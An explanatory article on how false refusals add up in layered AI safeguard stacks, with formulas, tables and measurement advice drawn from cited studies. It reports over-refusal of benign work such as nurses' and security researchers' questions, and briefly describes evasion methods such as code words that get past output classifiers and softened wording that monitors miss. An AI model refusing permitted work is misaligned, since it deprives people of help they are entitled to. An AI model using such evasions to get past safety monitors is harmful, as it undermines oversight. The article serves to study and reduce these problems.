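# False refusals in layered AI safeguards: how they add up, whom they affect and how to limit them

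## What a layered safeguard is and what counts as a false refusal

A large language model is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The most capable models can help with work in biology and computer security that an attacker would also find useful, so their developers try to block some kinds of help, especially with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and with attacks on computer systems. Because no single check does this reliably, developers put several around the same model. The user gets an answer only if the request passes every check. Each check is a layer, and the layers together form a stack.

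Every layer misses some dangerous requests, which is why systems use several, and every layer also stops some harmless ones. A false refusal occurs when the stack as a whole leaves a harmless request unanswered, whichever layer caused it. The people most at risk are those whose legitimate work sounds dangerous, such as nurses, vaccine researchers and network security staff.

### One question on its way through the stack

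A request is benign if its full answer would not help cause the harm that the safeguard exists to prevent. Suppose a nurse writes that a child has eaten castor beans, and asks what ricin, the poison in those beans, does in the body and which symptoms to watch for overnight. People have tried to use ricin as a weapon, but the nurse's question is benign because a list of symptoms would not help anyone make or deliver a poison.

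The question first reaches an input classifier, a smaller language model that scores a request before the main model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built one. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain English and had a language model generate training examples from it. Permitted topics included listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, while forbidden ones included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The nurse's question falls under the permitted topics, but a classifier that has learned to associate the word "ricin" with weapons may still flag it. Some stacks instead use a fixed rule at this stage, such as one that blocks text with statistically improbable wording. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compared a range of defences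 and found that rule-based checks were the most prone to refusing safe prompts. Many of the defences did worst on harmless prompts with sensitive wording, like the nurse's.

The next layer is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Operators have no setting to adjust this layer. For a long time, it was the main protection. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it explained that all its earlier models had run under a baseline standard that included such training, and that it was now adding classifiers. A trained refusal can also be partial. For example, the model might describe ricin in general terms but leave out the symptoms. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* counts both partial and full refusals of safe prompts as over-refusal.

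At every step of working on its answer, the model produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for a probe on a mid-sized model, against roughly 8 billion for one pass through a small separate language model. One odd token can make the score jump, so they averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. Even so, their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

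The last check is the output classifier, which scores the answer while the model is still writing it and cuts it off if the score gets too high. The nurse might read two sentences about early symptoms and lose the rest when the text turns to how the poison enters cells. Sharma and colleagues' version scored only the answer, and attackers exploited this by telling the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question. The change was meant to stop attackers, but it might also help the nurse, since her question makes clear that a patient needs treatment.

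Real stacks often have more than these four layers. Anthropic combines its automated systems with human review and also lists access controls and offline monitoring among its layers. Other layers change a request instead of stopping it. The seven-layer stack assembled for *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) included a standing instruction that primes the model to refuse, and a method that sends the model several copies of the question with some characters scrambled and takes a vote. The layers that follow one of these no longer receive exactly what the nurse wrote.

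### Two rates and a threshold

A single layer's false positive rate is the share of benign requests it flags, and its detection rate is the share of harmful requests it flags. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set Qwen3Guard, an openly available classifier, to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts. At that setting, it flagged 89% of a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The table below applies those two rates to 10,000 requests, assuming for illustration that 100 of them are harmful.

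| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Harmful requests | 89 | 11 | 100 |

The layer flags 188 requests, a flag rate of 1.88%, and more than half of those flags are wrong. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the layer would flag about 100 requests wrongly and 9 rightly. An operator who sees only the flag rate cannot tell these situations apart, because the rate counts both right and wrong flags.

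Classifiers and probes produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the layer flags. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and more benign ones with them. Karne moved the thresholds of seven monitors across a wide range and counted how many of 344 harmful requests each one missed. These were hard cases, which the protected model refused in blunt wording but answered when the wording was softer. Here are the results for two openly available classifiers:

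| False positives per 10,000 benign prompts | Requests WildGuard missed, of 344 | Requests Llama Guard 3 missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 298 | 338 |
| 50 | 221 | 330 |
| 100 | 177 | 321 |
| 200 | 133 | 309 |
| 500 | 80 | 294 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 272 |

With WildGuard, allowing 100 false positives instead of 10 catches another 121 harmful requests, but going from 500 to 1,000 catches only 41 more. Llama Guard 3 has a much worse tradeoff on these requests. Across the whole range, allowing 990 more false positives catches only 66 more harmful requests. Moving the threshold only selects a different row in the table, so catching more harmful requests with the same number of false positives requires a better classifier.

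A false positive rate also depends on which benign requests one counts. In Karne's tests, thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of everyday prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second collection. The gap is wider for specialists. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous breach worked. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts.

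Part of that gap resulted from choices Kramár and colleagues made. They set the threshold on a mix of ordinary traffic and real attacks that contained none of these look-alike questions. In the overall score they used to compare classifiers, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic counted 25 times as much as the rate on look-alikes, and they wrote that occasionally flagging a look-alike was acceptable. That is defensible for a product with a huge general audience, but it means that a security worker should expect flags nearly ten times as often as other programmers.

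### Why one flag is enough

The simplest way to combine layers is a veto rule: a flag from any one of them stops the request. The nurse then needs four passes in a row, and three good verdicts cannot rescue her from one bad one. (A developer can instead have a second layer check a flag before the request fails, an arrangement known as a cascade.)

The case for the veto is that every layer misses some attacks. As Alotaibi and Ahmed put the usual reasoning, "if one detector misses, another may catch." Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. They tested a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. The model alone refused 14% of the attempts, and with classifiers around it the system refused more than 95%. They also trained their input classifier to catch users who ask the model to disguise its answer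 so that it gets past the output classifier.

The argument holds only to the extent that the layers fail on different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that developers tend to assume this because the mechanisms look different, but seldom measure it. The limited evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier on attacks were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and that averaging the probe's and classifier's scores worked better than using either alone. Karne tested every pairing of seven monitors and found that 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same harmful requests more often than chance would predict.

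With false positives, unlike misses, the operator wants the layers to make the same mistakes. Each of Karne's monitors flagged 1% of benign prompts by itself, and under a veto rule the pairs flagged between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 2% that would result if no benign prompt were flagged by both. Most of these pairs overlapped in their misses but barely in their false positives.

### Error, margin and policy

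People use the word "over-blocking" for three different things, and an operator who mixes them up will try the wrong remedy.

The plainest kind of false refusal is a classifier error, in which the classifier flags a request that the developer did not intend the safeguard to stop. For example, Anthropic's new protections against weapons misuse for Claude Opus 4 did not aim to block single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent, but the company conceded that they "may incidentally prevent this." Refusing to give a student that formula would be an error by Anthropic's own standard.

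Developers know that classifiers miss some harmful requests and that attackers probe for gaps, so they deliberately leave a safety margin by blocking some harmless requests too. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are likely benign, and that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A minor jailbreak then unlocks only requests within the margin, where the answers are mostly harmless. For Fable 5, a highly capable model from June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any previous launch. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that the classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

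The margin would have affected the nurse too. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's own tests. It expected the largest gains in everyday health questions and clinical work.

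A toxicologist who studies how such poisons act gained much less from that update. Fable 5 still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design because Anthropic regards them as dual-use, meaning that they serve legitimate work but could also help someone cause harm. For example, legitimate work of this kind produced captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. In computer security, Anthropic also blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) and the writing of exploits, although it acknowledges that both are part of a security professional's daily work. It expects to keep blocking them until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are acting in good faith.

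A refusal is an error if a classifier that applied the developer's written rules perfectly would have allowed the request. Such a classifier would have allowed the student's question about sarin. It would still have blocked the toxicologist's request, because the rules cover toxicology, so that refusal follows the developer's policy. The toxicologist loses the answer just as the student does, but the same answer could help a poisoner, and nothing in the text of the request proves who is asking. A dual-use request is therefore not benign in the sense defined above, and its refusal should be counted separately, as a burden that the developer chose to impose on legitimate users.

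Requests blocked as part of the margin are harder to categorize. A perfect classifier would let them through, so flags on them are false positives, as Anthropic calls them, but the developer set the boundary there on purpose. The line between margin and policy is also blurry. Anthropic expects to allow many requests for low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. Published figures can combine all of these cases. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic's newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, partly because the model may now search for software vulnerabilities. That part of the improvement came from a change in what the rules allow, so it is little evidence of the classifier's accuracy.

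Anyone who runs or evaluates a stack needs to know its total refusal rate, which the rates of the single layers do not directly show. They also need to know whom it refuses, because an average over all traffic can look excellent while nurses and security workers are blocked every day. And they need to know what can be changed. Better training data can correct a classifier's error, and a developer who accepts more risk can narrow a margin. For dual-use work, the remaining options are to change the policy or to check who is asking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, gives qualifying security professionals access to the company's models with fewer blocking classifiers.

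## Predicting a stack's false refusal rate from its layers

Someone assembling a stack usually has a false positive rate for each layer and needs to know what share of benign requests the whole stack will refuse. Under a veto rule, a short formula gives that share if the layers make mistakes independently. If the layers tend to flag the same benign requests, the stack refuses fewer than this formula predicts, and a second formula gives the difference.

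### Layers that err independently

Let p₁ be the first layer's false positive rate, p₂ the second layer's, and so on. The nurse's question about castor beans gets past the first layer with probability 1 − p₁. Two layers are independent on benign requests if a flag from one makes a flag from the other neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting past both is then (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and each further layer multiplies the result by another such term. The stack refuses whatever does not get past all n layers, so its false refusal rate P is:

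P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The usual shorthand for a stack's false refusal rate is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of benign requests that layer i flags and ∏ means "multiply these together". If five layers each flag 2% of benign requests, the chance that a benign request gets past all of them is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so the stack refuses about 9.6% of benign requests.

Adding the rates gives a quick estimate, which is 10% here. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a request twice if two layers flag it. Five layers form ten pairs, and both layers in each pair flag the same 0.04% of requests, which accounts for the 0.4-point excess.

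Adding the layers' rates gives a poor estimate when the rates are high, as they can be for specialists. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifier flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Five independent layers that each had the lower rate would refuse 7.3% of questions, close to the sum of 7.5%. At the higher rate they would refuse 78%, but the sum is an impossible 130%.

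Two bounds on P hold whether or not the layers are independent. The stack refuses everything that its strictest layer flags, so P is at least the largest pᵢ. It cannot refuse more requests than the layers flag in total, so P is at most the sum of the pᵢ. For five layers at 2% each, P must lie between 2% and 10%. Assuming independence gives 9.6%, which is close to the upper bound, so an operator who makes that assumption at low rates is planning for nearly the worst case.

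False refusals add up across layers much as false alarms add up across statistical tests. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. In 1953 the statistician John Tukey introduced the term "family-wise error rate" for this kind of probability. Statisticians usually choose the overall rate they will accept and work backwards to a limit for each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the overall rate by the number of tests, and operators can divide the false refusal rate they will accept among layers in the same way.

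Medical researchers apply the formula to screening tests. White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, took false positive rates from 116 studies and applied them to the tests that American guidelines recommend for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases. A single mammogram wrongly flags 4.9% of healthy women, and a single Pap test 5.0%. Assuming independent results, they estimated that a non-smoking woman who has no pregnancies and never develops any of these diseases has an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive in her lifetime. The figure for a comparable man was 38.9%, because the guidelines recommend fewer tests for him, but adding routine prostate exams raised it to 74.2%.

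*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, applies the same formula to seven layers. Its estimates, based on published literature, put two layers at about 0% and the others at 0.5%, 3.5%, 1%, 2.5% and 0.5%. The formula gives a combined rate of 7.8%, which the paper calls unacceptable for a public service, so the design avoids a pure veto. In a simulation of four of the layers, however, the combined rate before any relaxation of the veto was 13.8%. The layer that analyses the meaning of messages reacted to security vocabulary and flagged 11.5% of benign messages, compared with an estimated 3.5%. With 11.5% in place of the estimate, the formula gives 15% for those four layers, which is much closer to the simulated result, so the error came more from the estimated rate than from the formula.

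### Layers that flag the same requests

For two layers, the stack's false refusal rate is the sum of their rates minus the share of requests that both flag. If the layers are independent, that share is p₁p₂. If they tend to flag the same requests, it is larger, and the correlation coefficient ρ measures by how much:

P = p₁ + p₂ − [p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))]

A ρ of 0 means that the layers' flags are uncorrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they flag exactly the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the expression in square brackets for harmful requests that two layers both miss, but it holds for any pair of yes-or-no results on the same inputs. Here are the results for two layers at 2% each:

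| Correlation ρ | Benign requests both layers flag | Benign requests the stack refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 2.98% |
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% |

Negative correlation makes almost no difference at these rates. Even if the two layers never flagged the same request, the stack would refuse 4%, 0.04 percentage points more than under independence.

The formula can also be used to estimate the correlation between layers from their combined rate. For Karne's pairs of monitors, set to 1% each, the combined rates of 1.5% to 1.9% imply correlations of about 0.5 to 0.1.

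An operator who guesses a value of ρ should check that it is possible. If one layer flags 1% of benign requests and another flags 5%, at most 1% of benign requests can be flagged by both, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. Entering a ρ of 1 would give a stack rate of 3.8%, which is impossible because the stricter layer alone flags 5%. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, ρ can reach 1 only if the two rates are equal, so the same value can mean different things for different pairs of layers.

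With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs do not determine the stack's false refusal rate. Suppose five layers each flag 2% of benign requests and every pair has a ρ of 0.5. The stack refuses the most, 5.9%, if all five layers flag the same 1.02% of requests and each flags another 0.98% alone. It refuses the least, 3.3%, if almost every refused request gets flags from exactly three layers. To get the exact rate, the operator has to run all the layers on the same benign requests and count how many receive at least one flag.

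In medicine, researchers could compare the independent prediction with a real outcome. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) describe the medical version of the veto rule, "believe the positive", in which one positive test is enough for a positive diagnosis, in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. They applied the rule to patients in Oxford who had taken a stool test for bowel cancer twice.

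The first test wrongly flagged 129 of the 1,299 people without cancer, or 9.9%. If a repeat test were independent and equally accurate, 18.9% of those without cancer would get at least one false positive. The actual figure was 13.6%, because the two tests often flagged the same people (correlation 0.479).

Repeating the test found no more cancers, though. The first test had found nine of the ten, and if the two tests' errors were independent, together they would be expected to find 99% of cases. Instead, both missed the same patient, and the second wrongly flagged another 48 people. Ten cancers are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, but the case shows how correlation can reduce the harm of an extra test while also removing its benefit.

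### What an extra layer gains and costs

A harmful request gets through a veto stack only if every layer misses it. If the layers miss independently, the stack's miss rate is the product of their miss rates. The table below assumes that each layer misses 20% of harmful requests and flags 2% of benign ones, and that both kinds of error are independent across layers. The last column also assumes that 1 in 100 requests is harmful.

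| Layers | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests refused | Extra false refusals per extra harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.0% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4% | 4.0% | 12 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.9% | 59 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 7.8% | 291 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 9.6% | 1,427 |

The fifth layer cuts misses from 0.16% to 0.032% and adds about 1.8 points of false refusals. Each new layer wrongly refuses nearly as many benign requests as the one before it, but only a fifth as many harmful requests reach it. The second layer therefore prevents far more misses than the fifth for each false refusal it adds.

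At the rates in the table, the fifth layer causes 1,427 false refusals for each extra harmful request it stops, so it is worth adding if one harmful answer would do more harm than that many false refusals. That is plausible for working instructions for a nerve agent, but not for an insulting poem. The tradeoff also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the number of false refusals for each extra harmful request stopped rises to about 144,000.

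The case for the fifth layer is stronger when attackers keep trying. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has an 80% chance of at least one success against four layers and a 27% chance against five. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from each refusal. If a single success could do great damage, the chance of at least one success is a better basis for comparison than the share of requests missed.

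All of these gains depend on the layers missing different requests. *CivicShield* multiplied estimated miss rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% for four layers and got 0.045%. With an assumed correlation of 0.7, it reported a combined rate of 8.2%. Its published interpolation formula gives about 4.3% for those inputs, so the exact figure is doubtful, and the paper says its estimates need testing. Even at 4.3%, the stack would miss nearly 100 times as many attacks as it would if the layers' misses were independent.

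A layer may also be unable to detect a particular kind of attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical stack and assumed detection rates. The main model refuses 60% of direct attempts to override its instructions, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so only 6% get through all three. Other kinds of attack face only one effective safeguard, and adding layers does little to stop them. Each layer still adds false refusals for legitimate users. With the input and output guardrails in place, the stack wrongly blocks 4.9% of legitimate requests.

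Operators face a conflict because layers that fail independently together catch the most misuse but also refuse the most benign requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a diverse layer refuses benign requests that the other layers would have let through. Adding a near-copy of an existing classifier would cause few extra false refusals, but it would also catch little misuse that the first had missed.

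This tradeoff is not mathematically necessary, because two layers' correlation on benign requests can differ from their correlation on harmful ones. According to Fanshawe and colleagues, medical tests combined under "believe the positive" should ideally give the same results on healthy people and different results on sick ones. The equivalent for a stack would be layers that wrongly flag the same benign requests but miss different attacks. Most of Karne's pairs showed nearly the opposite pattern, so an operator choosing between two candidate layers should measure both correlations.

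Researchers who study medical screening sometimes decide that extra detection does not justify the added false positives. *Modeling Cervical Cancer Screening Strategies With Varying Levels of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* compared one round of a cell test with three. The extra rounds improved detection by about 30% but raised false positives from 95 to 258 per 1,000 women. Most women with false positives would need a further examination, and the study called the three-round approach unsustainable.

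### Many calls in one session

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by opening files, running code and reading the results. Each step sends another call through the stack, so a user whose single questions almost never fail can still lose a long task. If every call has the same false refusal rate p and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one false refusal in n calls is:

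1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A rate of 0.05% per call becomes about 4.9% over 100 calls and 39% over 1,000. How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. The user may lose only a few seconds if the agent can rephrase the step and carry on, but hours of work if the flag ends the session.

Calls in one session are not independent, mainly because they tend to concern the same subject. The chemistry results above show how much one classifier's false positive rate can vary within a single field. Someone who spends a whole session on difficult chemistry faces the higher rate on every call, while someone planning a holiday may never face it.

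Suppose that 99% of sessions have a false refusal rate of 0.01% per call, and the other 1%, which deal with sensitive science, have a rate of 4%. The average is still about 0.05% per call. After 100 calls, about 1% of the ordinary sessions have had at least one false refusal, compared with 98% of the scientific ones. Across all sessions the figure is 2%, less than half of what the formula that assumes independence predicts from the average, even though the scientists can hardly finish a task.

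Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the chemistry questions while catching attacks equally well. But even if a better classifier cut the scientists' false refusal rate from 4% to 2% per call, 87% of their 100-call sessions would still have at least one false refusal. Keeping false refusals rare in long sessions requires a very low per-call rate on the user's own subject.

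Calls also share text, because an agent often resends much of the earlier conversation at each step. A classifier may therefore score the same paragraphs dozens of times. A passage that got through at step 10 will probably get through at step 11, so most of the new risk comes from whatever the agent has just added, such as a downloaded paper. Repeated calls with little new material add less risk than the formula predicts.

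Breast screening shows both effects. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, a study of women who attended repeated mammography, found a false positive rate of 4.07% at the first visit, 2.16% at the second and between 1.4% and 2.3% after that. The cumulative risk over ten visits was 18.2%, whereas compounding the first visit's rate over ten visits would have given 34%. The cumulative risk was 45.2% for women with a history of a lump and 17.2% for those without one.

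The bounds for layers also apply to calls. At an average false refusal rate of 0.05% per call, between 0.05% and 5% of 100-call sessions must have at least one false refusal. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, so an operator who runs agents should count, for each kind of work, the benign sessions with at least one false refusal.

### When layers change each other's input

The formulas assume that each layer either blocks a request or passes it on unchanged. Some layers do neither, such as a standing instruction that primes the model to refuse or a method that scrambles characters. Either one alone might still let the model answer the nurse's question, but together they could make it refuse.

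Even the upper bound then fails, because the stack can refuse requests that no single layer would have stopped. Alotaibi and Ahmed observed this when they assembled their seven layers. They also warn that a prediction for one sequence of layers does not carry over to another, because reordering the same layers creates a different system.

A simpler mistake is to count the main model's own refusals more than once. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a model that refused 8% of a set of benign prompts without safeguards. Two of their text filters blocked none of those prompts, but the refusal rate measured with either filter in place was still 8% because of the model's own refusals. Someone who entered 8% for each filter would predict 15.4% for the pair, although neither filter added any refusals. The operator can avoid this by entering the model's refusal rate once and, for each other layer, counting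 only the blocks that layer makes itself.

The product formula stays exact even when layers are correlated or change the request, provided the operator measures each layer's rate with the whole stack running. That rate is the share of benign requests the layer stops among those that passed every earlier layer. If the first layer stops 2% of benign requests and the second stops 1% of the rest, the chance of passing both is 0.98 × 0.99, so together they refuse 2.98%. But the operator can only obtain these rates by assembling the stack and running benign requests through it.

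## Measuring what the assembled stack refuses

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran that test on a stack they built by putting seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small openly available chat model from 2023, and combining them under a veto rule. They sent the stack 100 benign prompts from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that pairs harmful prompts with harmless counterparts, and 400 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They counted every prompt that got no answer as a false refusal.

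They also tested the same model with each layer on its own. The guard model in the table is a separate language model that classifies both the prompt and the answer.

| Layer around the model | Matched prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 8% | 16% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 8% | 16% |
| Probe on an early layer of the model | 15% | 17% |
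| Vote over scrambled copies of the prompt | 20% | 31% |
| Probe on a middle layer of the model | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Standing instruction that primes refusal | 39% | 86% |

The standing instruction causes more false refusals than any other layer. It blocks nothing itself, but it leads the model to decline requests it would otherwise have answered.

There are two ways to estimate the stack's rate from these tests. One is to count the prompts that at least one layer refused when tested alone, which is called the union. The other is to enter the rates in the formula for independent layers. Both estimates were lower than the rate of the assembled stack:

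| | Matched prompts | OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Union of the layers' separate refusals | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction for independent layers | 81% | 97% |
| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

The stack refused all 60 of the matched prompts that at least one layer had refused alone, and another 23 that none had. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the standing instruction and the vote over scrambled copies, the two layers that change how the model answers. They add that the probes read activations these layers have already altered, but that fits poorly with their description of the stack, in which the probes score the original prompt before either change takes effect.

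A more likely cause is that the model received scrambled versions of a sensitive-sounding question, along with an instruction that primed it to refuse, and refused most of them. The paper reports no test of those two layers together on benign prompts, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

### Counting the model's own refusals once

The predicted 81% is close to the measured 83% partly by coincidence, because the prediction counts Vicuna's own 8% refusal rate seven times, once for each layer.

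The published rates are enough to correct this. Of the 92 prompts that the model answered without safeguards, the standing instruction cost 31, the guard model and the middle probe 18 each, the vote 12, the early probe 7 and the two filters none. Suppose that every layer inherits the model's eight refusals and adds its own independently. The share of prompts that get an answer is then:

0.92 × (61/92) × (74/92) × (74/92) × (80/92) × (85/92) ≈ 0.32

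The corrected prediction is a false refusal rate of about 68%. The same calculation for OR-Bench gives about 92% instead of 97%. Both figures are recalculated from the published rates and do not appear in the paper.

Most of the gap between 81% and 60% came from counting the model's refusals seven times. Alotaibi and Ahmed took the gap as a sign that the layers refuse many of the same prompts, but the refusals that the layers add overlap much less than the gap implies. The correction also raises the assembled stack's excess over the independent prediction from 2 points to 15, so interactions between layers add more refusals than the original comparison suggests.

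The assumption behind the correction may not hold exactly, because a scrambled copy could get an answer where the original prompt did not. With only 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around the measured 83% runs from 74% to 89%, which excludes 68% but includes 81%. Three repetitions gave identical results, but they used the same prompts, so they add no evidence about others.

The 83% refusal rate is not a good estimate of how often a commercial stack would refuse benign requests, because the test prompts resemble harmful ones by design and the models are small and old. Thresholds that flag 1% of everyday instructions can flag far more of these prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama-2, another model from 2023. Even without safeguards, it refused 50% of the matched prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench prompts. The assembled stack refused all 500, so the repeat test could not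 show how the layers combine.

Five of the seven layers also made little difference to Vicuna's vulnerability to the main attack, so a sensible operator would have dropped them. The guard model alone cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, and the full stack cut it to 2%. An operator who used only the guard model would have refused 26% of the matched prompts instead of 83%, while letting through about one more attack per 100. However, the guard model alone let through 19% of attacks of a second kind, and the paper gives no figure for the full stack against them.

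### Finding the layer responsible

An operator can count the refusals that only one layer causes by removing that layer, rerunning the same benign prompts and seeing how many more get an answer. A stack of seven layers needs nine runs: one with no safeguards, one with the full stack and seven that each leave out a different layer.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model from the full stack, the refusal rate on matched benign prompts fell only from 83% to 82%, but the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 57%. The guard model had added 18 refusals when it was the only layer, but removing it from the full stack prevented just one because other layers refused the rest anyway. A list of each layer's separate rates would have made it look like one of the worst layers to keep.

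The counts from these removals do not add up to the stack's total. If the guard model and a probe both flag the nurse's question about castor beans, removing either one leaves the other to block it, so the refusal is counted against neither. If a standing instruction and a scrambling method cause a refusal only in combination, removing either one prevents it, so the operator counts the same refusal twice. It therefore helps to log every layer's decision on every prompt, and to remove two layers together when the log shows that they often flag the same prompts or when both change the model's input.

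Small differences may also be noise. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent identical prompts through the same defences again, 6.3% of the responses changed, even though they had set the model to always choose its most probable next token. The changes came from tiny arithmetic differences that depend on which prompts the computer processes together. Running the stack twice shows how many refusals appear or disappear when no layer has changed. A difference of one prompt in 100, like the one for the guard model, is too small to distinguish from zero.

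The run with no safeguards shows how many of the false refusals come from the model's own refusal training. Existing records can often be used to separate the model's refusals from a classifier's blocks too, because a classifier that blocks a request usually returns a fixed message in place of an answer. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a classifier block only if it matches this message exactly, and uses a language model to find refusals among the remaining replies. It warns that searching for similar wording would count some of the model's own refusals as blocks.

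In one test on harmful prompts, the classifier blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 and the model declined another 34 to 44. A simple count would have attributed all of these refusals to the classifier. On benign prompts, the same mistake would lead an operator to loosen the classifier when the model was causing the false refusals.

The method for recognising a refusal also affects the result. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) looks for typical refusal words, which is simple but misses polite replies that avoid the question. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a language model to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. Zhang and colleagues also count empty replies, since a provider's own filter may have removed the answer. An operator should settle these rules before the first run, because changing them between runs can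 look like an improvement in the stack.

For agents, completed tasks are a better measure than answered prompts. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested safeguards on agents that perceive their surroundings and plan physical actions. One agent completed 61.87% of its safe tasks with no safeguard. It completed 45.15% with a safeguard that flagged 26.76% of benign inputs, and 59.20% with one that flagged 2.68%. Completions fell roughly in proportion to the false positive rate, which suggests that the agent seldom recovered from a wrong flag.

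### Ordinary prompts and hard ones

The operator needs two separate sets of benign prompts. One set resembles what most users send and measures how often the stack refuses harmless requests overall. The other contains benign prompts that sound dangerous and measures how often a nurse or security worker might be refused. If the sets are combined, the average refusal rate depends mainly on how many prompts of each kind the tester included.

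The best-known hard set is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes its 250 safe prompts as handwritten and checked by experts. Many use an alarming word in a harmless sense, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues published in 2025, is much larger because language models generated its prompts. It covers ten sensitive categories, and the prompts in its hard subset were chosen because models tend to refuse them.

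Two papers that report results on the same benchmark, such as XSTest or OR-Bench, may not have used the same prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, for example, used 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 manually filtered prompts from OR-Bench.

Newer collections cover more situations. For *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew up rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and computer security. They used language models to write requests that break each rule, then to turn those requests into safe ones on the same topic. A classifier that reacts only to the topic will flag both versions.

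*Safety for Whom?* (2026) introduces FakeHarm, a dataset of 18 types of harmless prompts that sound harmful, including satire, historical discussion and questions from professional work. The researchers built it to train models to refuse less. They removed every prompt that the classifier WildGuard judged harmful and every prompt that the model being trained did not properly answer. Those filters are reasonable for training data, but the set can't be used to measure WildGuard's false positives, because any prompt it wrongly flagged is already gone. Before using a set of benign prompts to measure false refusals, an operator should check whether any layer of the stack was used to filter it.

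The refusal rate on any of these hard sets does not estimate the rate in production, because ordinary users seldom write such prompts. Suppose a stack refuses 20% of hard benign prompts and 0.05% of other benign prompts. If hard prompts make up 1% of benign traffic, the overall false refusal rate is about 0.25%. If they make up 10%, it is about 2%. That share cannot be determined from the test set. Selecting prompts that earlier models refused also raises the measured rate. Hard sets are more useful for comparing two versions of the same stack.

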